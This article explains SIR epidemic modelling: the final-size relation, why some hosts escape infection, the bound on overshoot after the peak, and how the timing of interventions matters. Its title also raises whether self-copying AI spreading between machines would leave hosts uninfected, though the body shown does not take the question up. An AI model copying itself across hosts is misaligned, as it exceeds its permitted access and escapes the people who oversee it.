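# Epidemic final size: why outbreaks leave some hosts uninfected, and whether self-copying AI would

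## What do epidemic models keep track of?

An epidemic model is a set of equations that describe how an infection spreads through a population. The most common one has three equations and two constants, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how fast a disease will spread and how many people will have had it by the end. Computer scientists and physicists have used the same mathematics to study rumours and malicious software, so a "host", the usual word for whatever carries the infection, may be a person, a rat or a machine.

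Suppose that a contagious disease enters a town of 10,000 people where nobody is immune. There is no vaccine, the schools stay open, and nobody moves in or out. The first case infects two people, and those two infect four. In the model, the outbreak grows, slows down and dies out, and about a fifth of the townspeople never catch the disease, although they were as easy to infect as their neighbours. If new cases had kept doubling, thirteen rounds would have been enough to infect the whole town.

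*A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) showed that an epidemic can end while "many susceptible individuals are still present", even if the germ remains as infectious as it was at the start. At the time, epidemics were commonly thought to end either because everyone who could catch the disease had done so or because the germ had lost its virulence.

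### Three groups and three equations

Hosts fall into three groups. Susceptible hosts can catch the infection. Infected hosts have it and can pass it on. Removed hosts can no longer do either, and they never return to the other groups. The letters S, I and R stand for the fraction of the population in each group, so S + I + R = 1 at all times, and the initials give the SIR model its name. With a prime to mark a rate of change (S′ is how fast the susceptible fraction is growing or shrinking), the equations, in the form that Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, use, are:

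S′ = −βSI

I′ = βSI − γI

R′ = γI

The term βSI is the rate of new infections. The constant β (beta) is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if every host it met were susceptible. Only a fraction S of the hosts it meets are susceptible, so one infected host causes βS new infections a day. Multiplying by I gives the total for all infected hosts. The term appears twice, with opposite signs, because every host that leaves the susceptible group joins the infected group.

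The term γI is the rate at which infected hosts stop being infectious. If γ (gamma) is 0.1 per day, a tenth of the infected hosts leave the group each day, and the average host is infectious for 1/γ, or ten days. A constant γ is a simplification, because it makes a host on its first day of illness as likely to recover by the next day as a host on its twentieth. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) points out that for many real diseases the infectious period clusters around a typical length.

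Suppose 100 of the 10,000 townspeople are infected and the rest are susceptible, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day. The 100 cause about 20 new infections in a day, while 10 of them recover or die. The number of infected people therefore rises by about 10 that day.

Infection requires contact between an infected host and a susceptible one, so each infected host infects others more slowly as susceptible hosts become scarce. Recovery and death don't require contact, so an infected host leaves the infected group at the same rate however many susceptible hosts remain.

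### Removed hosts include the dead

Kermack and McKendrick used "removed" for both people who are permanently immune and people who have died, because neither can catch the disease or spread it. In newer texts, the R in SIR often stands for "recovered", which hides the fact that the group also includes the dead.

The equations therefore do not give a death toll. To find the fraction of the population that has died, a modeller multiplies the removed fraction by a further number, the fatality f, which is the fraction of infected hosts that the infection kills. Two diseases with the same β and γ produce the same curves for S, I and R even if one kills nearly everybody who catches it and the other kills nobody.

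Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with an outbreak of plague in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. They needed the weekly number of removals but had weekly counts of deaths. Since at least 80 to 90 per cent of the reported cases died, they used deaths as an approximation of removals. For a disease that kills one in a thousand, a count of deaths would have missed nearly all the removals.

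An immune person still takes up some of the contacts of infected people, but a dead person doesn't. The basic equations ignore this difference. *The Kermack-McKendrick model*, a set of lecture slides by Arino, keeps the total population constant by leaving the dead in the count, while *The Kermack-McKendrick Epidemic Model and the Final Size Relation* (Brauer, 2021) does so by assuming that the disease kills nobody.

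### The reproduction number and the herd immunity threshold

An infected host causes β infections a day among fully susceptible contacts and does so for 1/γ days on average. The product is the basic reproduction number:

R0 = β/γ

In words, R0 is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. In the example town it is 0.2 × 10 = 2. (The R in R0 has nothing to do with the R for removed hosts. Readers who compare sources should also know that some authors, Arino among them, let S, I and R stand for numbers of people instead of fractions. The β in their equations is then a much smaller number, and R0 becomes βS/γ, with S taken at the start of the outbreak.)

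R0 is often misread, as Delamater, Street and colleagues explain in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (2019). It is a number of cases per case and has no unit of time, so an infection that each host passes to two others within a week has the same R0 as one that each host passes to two others over ten years. R0 also doesn't measure how ill people get. The same germ can have a different R0 in different places, because β depends on how often people meet as well as on how easily the germ passes between them. For measles, Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3 in different settings.

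R0 describes the situation at the start. Once some hosts are no longer susceptible, an infected host infects fewer others, on average R0·S of them, and this is the effective reproduction number. It comes straight out of the second equation, which one can rewrite as

I′ = γI(R0·S − 1)

The infected fraction grows when R0·S is above 1 and shrinks when R0·S is below 1. Here is the arithmetic for the example town.

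| Susceptible fraction S | Effective reproduction number R0·S | New infections a day per 100 infected | Removals a day per 100 infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Infections start to fall when S reaches 1/R0. At that point, a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is no longer susceptible. This fraction, called the herd immunity threshold, is 50 per cent for R0 = 2 and about 92 to 94 per cent for the R0 range of 12 to 18 that textbooks traditionally give for measles.

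A population can cross the threshold through vaccination or infection, with very different results. If a health service vaccinates more than half of the town before the disease arrives, the effective reproduction number is below 1 from the first day and no epidemic can take off. (R0 is still 2, as Delamater and colleagues stress, because its definition assumes that everybody is susceptible.) If the town crosses the threshold through infection, it does so at the height of the epidemic, when many people are still ill.

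For R0 = 2, a formula in Arino's slides gives an infected fraction of about 15 per cent at the peak of infections. In a town of 10,000, 5,000 people have caught the disease by then, of whom about 1,530 still have it and 3,470 have recovered or died. If the disease kills 10 per cent of those it infects, about 350 of the 3,470 are dead. A reporter could accurately give 5,000, 1,530 or 350 as the size of the epidemic, and a good deal of confusion about how outbreaks end comes from switching between these figures without saying so.

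The 1,530 people who are still ill go on infecting others, though fewer than one each on average, so the epidemic continues well past the threshold. The final size is the fraction of the population that has been infected by the end of the outbreak, which equals 1 − S at that point. Many epidemiologists call it the attack rate, but Brauer considers that name technically wrong because the quantity is a ratio with no unit of time.

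### What the model assumes

The three equations describe a closed population, in which nobody is born, arrives, leaves, or dies of other causes during the outbreak. Kermack and McKendrick justified this assumption on the grounds that an epidemic is short compared with a human life. That is reasonable for influenza in one winter but wrong for an infection that circulates for decades.

They also assume that every host is equally likely to meet every other host (uniform mixing) and that all susceptible hosts are equally easy to infect. Real people meet their families, colleagues and classmates far more than they meet strangers. But these assumptions make it harder to explain why a fifth of the population escapes infection in the model, because nobody in it is isolated or naturally resistant, as those who escape in a real town might be.

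The model also assumes that immunity is complete and permanent. A removed host never becomes susceptible again, so S can only fall and the outbreak has a definite final size. Other models drop this assumption. In the SI model, infected hosts never recover and stay infectious. In the SIS model, a host that clears the infection can catch it again immediately, so the infection may persist indefinitely.

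Behaviour doesn't change either. β stays constant throughout the epidemic, so nobody stays at home because the neighbours are ill, and no government intervenes. This is probably the assumption that human populations break most readily. R0 depends on contact rates, so if frightened people reduce their contact with others, β falls and a calculation from the original R0 will predict too many infections.

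Finally, the equations treat the population as a continuous quantity, although it consists of individuals. This causes little error when thousands are infected, but it can be badly misleading when only three are, because all three may recover before they infect anyone. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that an outbreak can die out by chance in this way even when R0 is above 1.

Kermack and McKendrick treated the human plague epidemic in Bombay as a reflection of one among rats. They had to assume that all the rats were equally susceptible and equally exposed, and that there were enough fleas for the infection to behave as if it passed directly from rat to rat. They wrote that none of their assumptions held strictly, and warned readers not to deduce the values of the constants from the fit of the curve.

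### Where the model came from

William Ogilvy Kermack, a biochemist, and Anderson Gray McKendrick, a physician who had served in India, both worked at the laboratory of the Royal College of Physicians in Edinburgh. The model in their 1927 paper was more general than the three equations that now carry their names. It let a host's infectiousness, and its chance of recovering or dying, vary with the time since it was infected, so a disease could be most contagious on the third day, for example, and hardly at all on the tenth. The three equations appear in the paper as a special case, under the heading "Constant Rates". Breda, Diekmann and colleagues (2012), in *On the formulation of epidemic models (an appraisal of Kermack and McKendrick)*, complain that even experienced experts think the special case is the whole paper, and conclude that hardly anyone reads it. The paper also doesn't use R0.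 Kermack and McKendrick worked instead with a threshold population density, below which no epidemic can start, and the modern R0 is the actual density divided by that threshold. According to Delamater and colleagues, the reproduction number came from demography, where it was a count of offspring, and George MacDonald brought it into epidemiology in the 1950s. The 1927 model was neglected for decades until, according to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*, Roy Anderson and Robert May took it up again in 1979.

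## Why does an SIR epidemic stop before it has infected everyone?

An infected host can pass the infection on for only a limited time. As susceptible hosts become scarce, each infected host infects fewer others in that time. Once each infects fewer than one other on average, the number of infected hosts falls, and it can reach zero while many susceptible hosts remain.

In the example town, where R0 is 2, an infected person infects only 0.4 others on average once only 20 per cent of the townspeople are still susceptible. If 100 people are ill at that stage, they infect about 40 more, who infect 16, who infect 6, and after a few more rounds nobody has the disease. Those 100 people lead to fewer than 70 further cases, so the outbreak runs out of infected people while about 2,000 townspeople are still susceptible.

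The epidemic stops before infecting everyone because infected people recover or die. When 20 per cent of the town is susceptible, an infected person infects someone about once every 25 days, which is too slow to sustain an outbreak of a disease that lasts ten days. If people stayed infectious forever, even transmission this slow would eventually reach every susceptible person.

### Deriving the relation from the equations

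The final size follows from the three equations without any need to work out what happens on each day. One thing needs proof beforehand, namely that infections really do fall to zero. Ma and Earn (2006), in *Generality of the Final Size Formula for an Epidemic*, prove it by adding S and I together. A new infection moves a host from one group to the other and leaves the sum unchanged, while a removal lowers it, so

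(S + I)′ = −γI

The sum S + I starts at 1 and cannot go below 0. If the infected fraction I settled above zero, the sum would keep falling at a constant rate and eventually become negative. So I has to fall to zero.

The next step is to divide the equation for S′ by the equation for R′:

S′/R′ = −βSI/(γI) = −R0·S

The infected fraction I cancels, leaving the fall in S for each small rise in R, however long that rise takes. In the example town, there are 200 new infections for every 100 removals at the start of the outbreak, but 40 when only 20 per cent of the town is susceptible.

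A quantity that falls in proportion to its own size falls exponentially. At the start almost everybody is susceptible and nobody is removed (S = 1 and R = 0), so integrating gives

S = exp(−R0·R)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This holds throughout the outbreak. At the end I is zero and every host is either susceptible or removed. If z is the final size, then R = z and S = 1 − z, and the equation becomes

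z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

This is the final-size relation. The only property of the disease in it is R0.

It takes one more line to show that some hosts always escape. R is a fraction of the population and can never exceed 1, so

S = exp(−R0·R) ≥ exp(−R0) > 0

For R0 = 2 the lower bound is 0.135, so at least 13.5 per cent of the town must escape. (The true figure is higher, about 20 per cent, because R never gets as far as 1.)

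The bound is easier to see by counting days of illness. Each of the 10,000 townspeople can have the disease at most once, for ten days on average, so the town can have at most 100,000 person-days of infection. On each of those person-days, a given susceptible person has a 0.2/10,000 risk of catching the disease from that patient. These risks add up to at most 2, and because they are spread over many small exposures, the person escapes infection with probability at least exp(−2). Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, make the same argument for the general model of 1927. They call a susceptible host's risk per unit of time the force of infection, and the fraction still susceptible is exp(−w), where w is the force of infection added up since the outbreak began. Because w is bounded, the fraction cannot reach zero.

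Few diseases arrive in a population where everybody is susceptible. Ma and Earn also give a version of the equation for any starting point. When there are few first cases, it is z = S(0)·(1 − exp(−R0·z)), where S(0) is the fraction susceptible at the start. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 townspeople are vaccinated before the disease arrives and the vaccine works perfectly. With R0 = 2, the epidemic then infects about 3,580 people instead of 7,970. The 3,000 vaccinations prevent nearly 4,400 infections, many of them among unvaccinated people.

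### Deriving it from one person's chance of escape

The algebra proves the relation but does little to explain why it contains an exponential. A second derivation explains the exponential and needs no differential equations.

Count a contact as infectious if it would infect the other person, should that person be susceptible. In a population of N people, an epidemic of final size z infects zN of them. Each makes R0 infectious contacts on average, so the epidemic involves R0·z·N infectious contacts in all. If every contact falls on a random member of the population, it misses any particular person with probability 1 − 1/N. The chance that all of them miss her is

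(1 − 1/N)^(R0·z·N) ≈ exp(−R0·z)

and the approximation is very close when N is large. But everyone has the same chance of escaping, so this chance must equal the fraction of the population that does escape, which is 1 − z. That gives the final-size relation again. Diekmann and colleagues call it a "probabilistic consistency condition": only one size of epidemic above zero produces exactly as many infectious contacts as are needed to infect that many people.

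For the example town, the relation gives a final size of 79.7 per cent, or about 7,968 people. They make about 15,936 infectious contacts, and the chance that a given person avoids all of them is 0.9999 to the power of 15,936, or 0.203. The contacts should therefore miss about 2,030 people, which closely matches the 2,032 left uninfected according to the relation. About 3,240 people receive exactly one infectious contact and about 4,730 receive two or more. About 2,000 people can escape 16,000 infectious contacts because half of those contacts reach people who have already been infected.

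*A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) models an epidemic by deciding in advance whom each person would infect if infected, and drawing an arrow from that person to each of them. The people who catch the disease are those who can be reached from the first case by following the arrows. In a large population with random contacts, the number of arrows pointing at a person follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean R0. A person escapes infection if everyone with an arrow pointing at them escapes too.

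This explains the lower bound. For R0 = 2, a Poisson distribution predicts that 13.5 per cent of people have no arrows. These 1,353 townspeople would escape even if everybody else caught the disease, because nobody would have passed it to them. Another 550 or so have a single potential infector, who also escapes. About 130 have two or more, all of whom escape. The three groups add up to the 2,032 survivors that the relation predicts.

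These 2,032 people escaped infection only by luck. If the same epidemic ran again with new random contacts, most of them would catch it.

### How many escape at each value of R0

The unknown z stands on both sides of the relation, and no rearrangement with ordinary functions isolates it. The easiest way to solve it is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* starts from a guess of 1, and for R0 = 2 this produces

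1 → 0.865 → 0.823 → 0.807 → 0.801 → 0.798 → … → 0.797

If everybody in the town caught the disease, there would be two infectious contacts per resident, and 13.5 per cent of residents would still receive none. So at most 86.5 per cent can have caught it. But if 86.5 per cent caught it, there would be only 1.73 infectious contacts per resident, which would miss 17.7 per cent. Repeating this correction brings the estimates closer together until the number of people infected is consistent with the number of contacts.

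A guess of 0 would have stayed at 0, because z = 0 always satisfies the relation. This solution describes an infection that never takes off, and it is the only solution when R0 is 1 or less. When R0 is above 1, a second, larger solution gives the size of the epidemic if one occurs.

| R0 | Final size | Never infected, per million people | Lower bound exp(−R0), per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
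| 1.1 | 17.6% | 823,900 | 332,900 |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 417,200 | 223,100 |
| 2 | 79.7% | 203,200 | 135,300 |
| 3 | 94.0% | 59,500 | 49,800 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6,980 | 6,740 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 45 | 45 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The final size rises steeply just above R0 = 1. Raising R0 from 1.1 to 1.5 more than triples the final size, so for a mildly contagious disease a small error in R0 produces a large error in the forecast. At the high end of the table, the final size hardly changes, but the number of people who escape infection still falls by a factor of about 150 between R0 = 5 and R0 = 10.

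The lower bound is a poor estimate when R0 is small but becomes excellent as R0 grows. When R0 is large, nearly everyone catches the disease, so those who stay uninfected are almost all people whom nobody would have infected even if the whole population had caught it.

The SIR model always leaves some fraction of the population uninfected, but at high R0 that fraction can be less than one person. At R0 = 15, it amounts to 0.3 of a person in a city of one million, so the most likely outcome is that everyone is infected. The expected number of uninfected people drops below one when R0 exceeds the natural logarithm of the population size, which is about 9.2 for the town of 10,000, 13.8 for a city of one million, and 22.8 for a well-mixed population of eight billion. The textbook range for measles, 12 to 18, includes the threshold for the city. The model leaves about six people in a million uninfected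 at R0 = 12 and 0.015 at R0 = 18.

The theorem guarantees that the uninfected fraction is above zero, but not that anyone in a particular population will escape infection. Whether that fraction amounts to two thousand people or none depends on R0 and the population size, so anyone who cites the SIR model as a reason to expect some people to escape needs to give both numbers.

### Why the length and timing of infections do not matter

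The final size doesn't depend on the constant recovery rate in the simple SIR equations, which is unrealistic. The argument from one person's chance of escape depends only on the number of infectious contacts, not on when they happen. Suppose that every patient in the example town is infectious for exactly ten days, or that half are infectious for one day and half for nineteen, or that all of them are contagious only on the third day and infect two people then. In each case R0 is 2 and the epidemic infects 80 per cent of the town, although the three epidemics would spread at quite different speeds.

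Varying the length of infection changes a person's chance of escaping infection by a given patient only slightly. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) sets an exercise about a village of 100 people, with values loosely based on Ebola, in which an infected villager makes 1.8 infectious contacts a week and is infectious for one week on average. If every infection lasts exactly a week, a neighbour escapes infection by a given patient with probability 0.98216. If the lengths vary as in the simple SIR equations, the probability is 0.98232. The difference would be negligible in a city, because when the risk from one patient is tiny, doubling the length of an infection almost exactly doubles the risk, so only the average length matters.

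Ma and Earn proved that the final size formula still holds in more complicated models. They first allowed several stages of infection with different transmission rates, as in HIV. A latent period counts as a stage with a transmission rate of zero, and R0 is the sum, over all stages, of the transmission rate times the average duration. They then let the duration of each stage follow any distribution with a finite average. The proof relies on the fact that the time spent infectious, added up over everyone in the epidemic, equals the number of people infected times the average infectious period. Any two diseases with the same average infectious period therefore expose a susceptible person to the same total risk.

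Super-spreaders don't change the final size either. In the SARS epidemic of 2003, some patients infected at least ten times as many people as the average patient did. Ma and Earn showed that when transmission rates vary between infected people, the final size still depends only on the average rate. In Miller's picture, a super-spreader has many outgoing arrows and other people have few, but the arrows still land at random, so each person's chance of having an arrow point to them is unchanged. Unequal susceptibility, however, does change the final size.

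Treatment and hospital care fit the same pattern. In *Epidemic Models I*, Brauer models treated patients as less infectious and finds that treatment changes the final size only by lowering the reproduction number. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* includes stays in hospital and intensive care, but the rates that govern them drop out of the final-size formula, so they affect how many beds a city needs without changing how many people fall ill.

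In *A Final Size Relation for Epidemic Models*, Arino, Brauer and colleagues (2007) extended the relation to populations with several kinds of susceptible host, such as people only partly protected by a vaccine. The single equation becomes a set of linked equations, one for each kind. The researchers also note that the approach fails if immunity wears off, because recovered hosts become susceptible again and the infection may never die out, leaving no final size to calculate.

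Ma and Earn concluded that when a new respiratory disease appears, only a better estimate of R0 is likely to improve the forecast of its final size. That seems too strong, because other researchers have found changes to the model that make the formula fail without changing R0. In the model in *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks*, people repeatedly meet the same few neighbours, and the distribution of infectious periods then affects the final size. A patient can infect a given neighbour only once, so someone who is infectious for nineteen days spends part of that time meeting neighbours who have already caught the disease.

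*An epidemic model with short-lived mixing groups* models people meeting in temporary groups instead of pairs. With R0 and the recovery rate held fixed, larger groups make the epidemic smaller, and with very large groups the final size can be barely above the herd immunity threshold. For R0 = 2, that would be just over 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the standard model. By contrast, the formula can also underestimate the epidemic's size. According to *Positive feedback loops exacerbate the influence of superspreaders in disease transmission*, it does so when there is a positive feedback loop among super-spreaders, but it holds when they are a fixed share of those infected.

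The escape argument assumes that every infected person is equally likely to infect a given susceptible person, no matter when they fall ill. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this fails if people become more careful as cases mount, because somebody infected early is then more likely to infect others than somebody infected at the height of the outbreak.

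### A preprint that disputes the result

Duclos and Reichert (2022), in *A Solution to the Kermack and McKendrick Integro-Differential Equations*, reject the standard account. The paper is a preprint on medRxiv, a server where medical researchers post work before peer review. It presents what its authors consider the first exact solution of the general 1927 model, and they conclude from it that an epidemic can infect everybody. (They use "herd immunity" to mean that some people are never infected, which is not the same thing as the herd immunity threshold.)

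One of their objections is that the usual proof is circular. Textbooks divide the equation for S′ by S, which is legitimate only if S is never zero, and that S is never zero is what they want to prove. The complaint is fair as a comment on presentation, but one can do the proof without dividing by S at all. Let w be the force of infection βI added up since the start, so that w′ = βI, and look at the product S·exp(w). Its rate of change is

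S′·exp(w) + S·βI·exp(w) = −βSI·exp(w) + βSI·exp(w) = 0

The product therefore keeps its starting value of 1, so S = exp(−w). Since w can never exceed R0, S can never reach zero. Miller sets this calculation as an exercise. Arino and colleagues prove that susceptible hosts also remain at the end in their wider class of models.

The other objection, from Duclos and Reichert, is that infectivity (β) must grow without limit as susceptible people run out, partly because its units include the density of susceptible people. But a quantity's units don't determine how it changes. Petrol is priced per litre, for example, and that price doesn't rise as the tank empties. In the 1927 model, a host's infectivity depends on how long ago it caught the infection, not on how many susceptible hosts are left.

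The disagreement comes from the equation Duclos and Reichert start with. In it, the rate of new infections is a coefficient times I, with no factor of S. They argue that the coefficient is a property of the disease and roughly constant, at least early on. If it stays constant, an infected person goes on infecting others at the same rate when one susceptible person is left in town as when everyone is susceptible. To get the same behaviour from the SIR equations, β would have to become infinite as S approached zero.

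For constant parameters and a single first case, their solution gives a total of e^P infections regardless of population size, where P is their counterpart of R0. With P = 2, it predicts about seven infections, whether the epidemic starts in a village or a large country. With P = 10, it predicts about 22,000, which in a town of 10,000 is more than the number of residents.

They also tested the solution on Covid-19 data from six countries. They estimated its constants from nine days of data after containment measures began and compared its predictions with the first 45 days under those measures. The predictions correlated closely with total cases (R² above 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit), but total cases can only rise, and many smooth curves would fit them well. For daily new cases, R² ranged from 0.29 to 0.90. The comparison also could not test whether an unchecked epidemic would reach the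 last susceptible person, because governments were containing these outbreaks. Duclos and Reichert still kept the solution in a second preprint, *A Hybrid Integro-Differential Equation and Network Based Model of Epidemics* (2024).

Their claim about survivors therefore holds for their own equations but not for those of Kermack and McKendrick. But they are right that the standard result depends on β staying finite. That result would fail if carriers could seek out the remaining susceptible hosts and find them as quickly when few were left as when there were many.

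## How many hosts are infected after the peak?

Infections peak when an epidemic reaches the herd immunity threshold, but the epidemic continues after that. In the example town, R0 is 2 and 5,000 people have caught the disease by the peak. About 1,530 of them are still ill at that point, and the epidemic goes on to infect another 2,968 people.

Handel, Longini and Antia (2006), in *What is the best control strategy for multiple infectious disease outbreaks?*, named this excess the overshoot. It is the difference between the susceptible fraction at the threshold, 1/R0, and the susceptible fraction at the end of the epidemic, S∞:

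overshoot = 1/R0 − S∞

For R0 = 2 this is 0.5 − 0.203, or 29.7 per cent of the population.

The 1,530 ill people lead to almost 3,000 further infections, even though each infects fewer than one other person on average, because the effective reproduction number falls gradually, from 1 at the peak to 0.41 at the end. The 1,530 infect slightly fewer people than their own number, those people infect fewer again, and the chain takes many rounds to die out. Averaged over the whole decline, each ill person infects about 0.66 others.

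Deaths lag further behind. If the disease kills 10 per cent of those it infects, about 350 townspeople have died by the peak and about 800 by the end. Of the 450 who die after the peak, roughly 150 were already ill at the peak and 300 caught the disease later.

### The largest possible overshoot

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the overshoot in the basic SIR model can never exceed 29.84 per cent of the population. Their proof starts from the final-size relation, written here in terms of S∞:

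S∞ = exp(−R0·(1 − S∞))

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives R0:

R0 = −ln(S∞)/(1 − S∞)

Substituting this into the formula for the overshoot removes R0, so that only one unknown remains:

overshoot = (1 − S∞)/(−ln S∞) − S∞

The right-hand side is zero if nobody catches the disease (S∞ = 1), and it shrinks to zero as S∞ approaches 0. In between it is positive, so it must have a maximum somewhere, and at the maximum its derivative is zero. Differentiating gives the condition

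(ln S∞)² = ln S∞ − 1 + 1/S∞

Apart from S∞ = 1, the only solution is S∞ = 0.1664. If u = −ln S∞, the condition becomes e^u = 1 + u + u², whose only positive solution is u = 1.793. The corresponding R0 is 2.151, the overshoot is 0.2984 and the final size is 0.8336, so about five people in six catch the disease.

The bound also applies to the general model of 1927, because that model has the same final-size relation. In the general model, however, the number of infected hosts need not peak exactly at the threshold, so Nguyen and colleagues define the threshold as the fraction of hosts that one would have to remove beforehand to prevent an outbreak.

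| R0 | Infected by the peak | Overshoot | Final size | Share of all infections that come after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 9% | 18% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 25% | 58% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 37% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% | 94% | 29% |
| 5 | 80% | 19% | 99% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

When R0 is only slightly above 1, the overshoot is small because the whole epidemic is small. When R0 is high, most people are infected before the peak, so few are left to infect afterwards. At R0 = 10, for example, only 10 per cent of the population is still susceptible at the peak, so the overshoot cannot exceed 10 per cent, even though nearly all of those people catch the disease. Near its maximum, the overshoot changes fairly little with R0, and Nguyen and colleagues list the original strain of Covid-19, SARS, diphtheria, monkeypox and Ebola in that region.

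The share of infections that come after the peak, by contrast, falls steadily as R0 rises. As R0 comes down towards 1, the share approaches one half, because a small epidemic takes the susceptible fraction about as far below the threshold as it started above it. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues write that the overshoot equals the whole outbreak when R0 = 1, which is true only in the sense that both are zero.

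Dutch measles records provide a test of this. *A Measles Epidemic Threshold in a Highly Vaccinated Population* compares the sizes of outbreaks in the Netherlands between 1976 and 2004 with the fraction of people who were susceptible at the start of each epidemic year. Major outbreaks occurred only when that fraction was above about 4.3 per cent. If outbreaks stopped as soon as the susceptible fraction fell to this threshold, there would be one case for every susceptible person above it. The basic model predicts nearly two when the excess is small. The observed figure was 1.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.43 to 1.79), so the outbreaks overshot the threshold, but by less than the model predicts.

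### What temporary measures can prevent

The overshoot is the part of an epidemic that temporary measures can permanently prevent. Suppose a town has no vaccine and can restrict contact only for a limited time. When the restrictions end, β returns to its old value, and any remaining or newly imported case can start another wave if more than 1/R0 of the population is susceptible. So unless the infection disappears, at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population will eventually catch it. The best the town can do is finish at that threshold with hardly anyone still ill.

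Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, calculated how strong the measures must be if they begin at the start of the outbreak and last until it has almost died out. Measures that cut transmission by a fraction c reduce the reproduction number to R0·(1 − c). Requiring the final-size relation to end at S = 1/R0 gives

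ln R0 = (1 − c)·(R0 − 1)

c = 1 − ln(R0)/(R0 − 1)

For R0 = 2, c is about 0.31. A cut of 31 per cent lowers the reproduction number to 1.39, at which an outbreak infects exactly half the population. The next table shows what happens in the town of 10,000 with smaller and larger cuts, assuming that a few infections survive the measures or arrive from elsewhere afterwards.

| Cut in transmission | Reproduction number during the measures | Infected during the measures | Infected afterwards | Total infected |
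|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – | – | 7,970 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 6,910 | 0 | 6,910 |
| 31% | 1.39 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 1,760 | 5,490 | 7,250 |
| 60% | 0.8 | very few | about 7,970 | about 7,970 |

A cut of 45 per cent results in fewer infections than a cut of 15 per cent while it lasts, but it leaves 82 per cent of the town susceptible, and the second wave brings total infections above the total for the 15 per cent cut. A cut of 60 per cent only postpones the epidemic. Handel and colleagues described this pattern in 2006, when they compared control that was too weak, too strong and optimal.

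Stopping too early is about as harmful. If the town makes the ideal cut of 31 per cent but ends it once 3,000 people have been infected, each ill person then infects 1.4 others, and total infections reach about 7,260.

Reaching the threshold doesn't prevent a large number of further infections if many people are still ill. If restrictions end at the threshold with 100 people ill, the basic equations give about 930 further infections. With 10 people ill they give about 310, though chance would matter a great deal with so few. The number of further infections is roughly proportional to the square root of the number ill, so cutting the number ill to a tenth prevents only about two thirds of them. For this reason, *Beyond just "flattening the curve"* recommends tightening measures slightly towards the end, when relaxing them might seem safe.

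Measures that start late must be stricter, and Kollepara and colleagues also give a formula for this case. If the example town does nothing until 3,000 people have been infected, the ideal cut in transmission rises from 31 to 48 per cent. If it waits until 4,000 have been infected, the ideal cut is 63 per cent. If it waits until the peak, only a complete stop to transmission would avoid the overshoot.

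Handel and colleagues also examined two plans with changing measures. In one, a government keeps adjusting its measures so that the effective reproduction number stays slightly above 1. In the other, it takes no measures before the threshold and the strictest possible ones after it. They judged the second plan best for preventing drug resistance. In the example town, however, about 1,530 people would be ill at once under that plan, compared with about 430 under a steady cut of 31 per cent. For a town with a small hospital, that difference may matter more than the final size, which is the same under both.

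Cautious behaviour can have a similar effect to planned measures. In *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases*, a modelled epidemic with R0 = 2 infects exactly half the population once enough people take sufficiently effective precautions. Beyond that point, more caution doesn't reduce the total further, presumably because the infection can return as people relax.

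*How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks* notes, however, that stricter control reduces infections in a community that faces only one outbreak. It becomes counterproductive only when the infection returns and the community cannot repeat the measures. Kollepara and colleagues acknowledge that their equations can't represent elimination, because the infected fraction keeps declining without ever reaching zero. Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and several other places eliminated Covid-19 locally while they were still far from the threshold. A vaccine that arrives before the measures end would also change the answer, because it can take the population past the threshold without infections.

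The "ethical dilemma" in the title of Kollepara and colleagues' paper arises when some groups have more contact than others. A population can then reach the threshold through many combinations of infections across its groups. The combination with the fewest infections overall sometimes requires more infections in one group than that group would have had with no measures. Kollepara and colleagues compare this to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills someone else.

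### Does the bound hold in other models?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their bound against several ways of vaccinating a population. If a health service vaccinates a fraction V before the outbreak with a perfect vaccine, the largest possible overshoot is 0.2984·(1 − V), because vaccinated people take no part in the epidemic. With 30 per cent vaccinated, that is about 21 per cent of the population. They also modelled susceptible people seeking vaccination at a rate proportional to the number of infected people, which gives a total vaccination rate of λSI. Each susceptible person who leaves that group is then infected with probability β/(β + λ) and otherwise vaccinated, and the overshoot is multiplied by that probability. They found no formula for vaccination at a constant rate per susceptible person, but their numerical results stayed below the bound.

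Changing how infection depends on the number of susceptible hosts has a larger effect. *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence* (Nguyen, 2023) replaces the rate of new infections, βSI, with βf(S)I and repeats the calculation for several functions f.

| Rate of new infections proportional to | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|
| S (the basic model) | 0.298 |
| e^S − 1 | 0.296 |
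| sin(S) | 0.293 |
| sin(2πS/3) | 0.253 |
| S³ | 0.217 |

With S³, transmission slows much faster than in the basic model as susceptible hosts become scarce. The overshoot is then largest at R0 = 6.8, where 31 per cent of hosts escape infection. In the basic model, only about 0.1 per cent escape at that R0.

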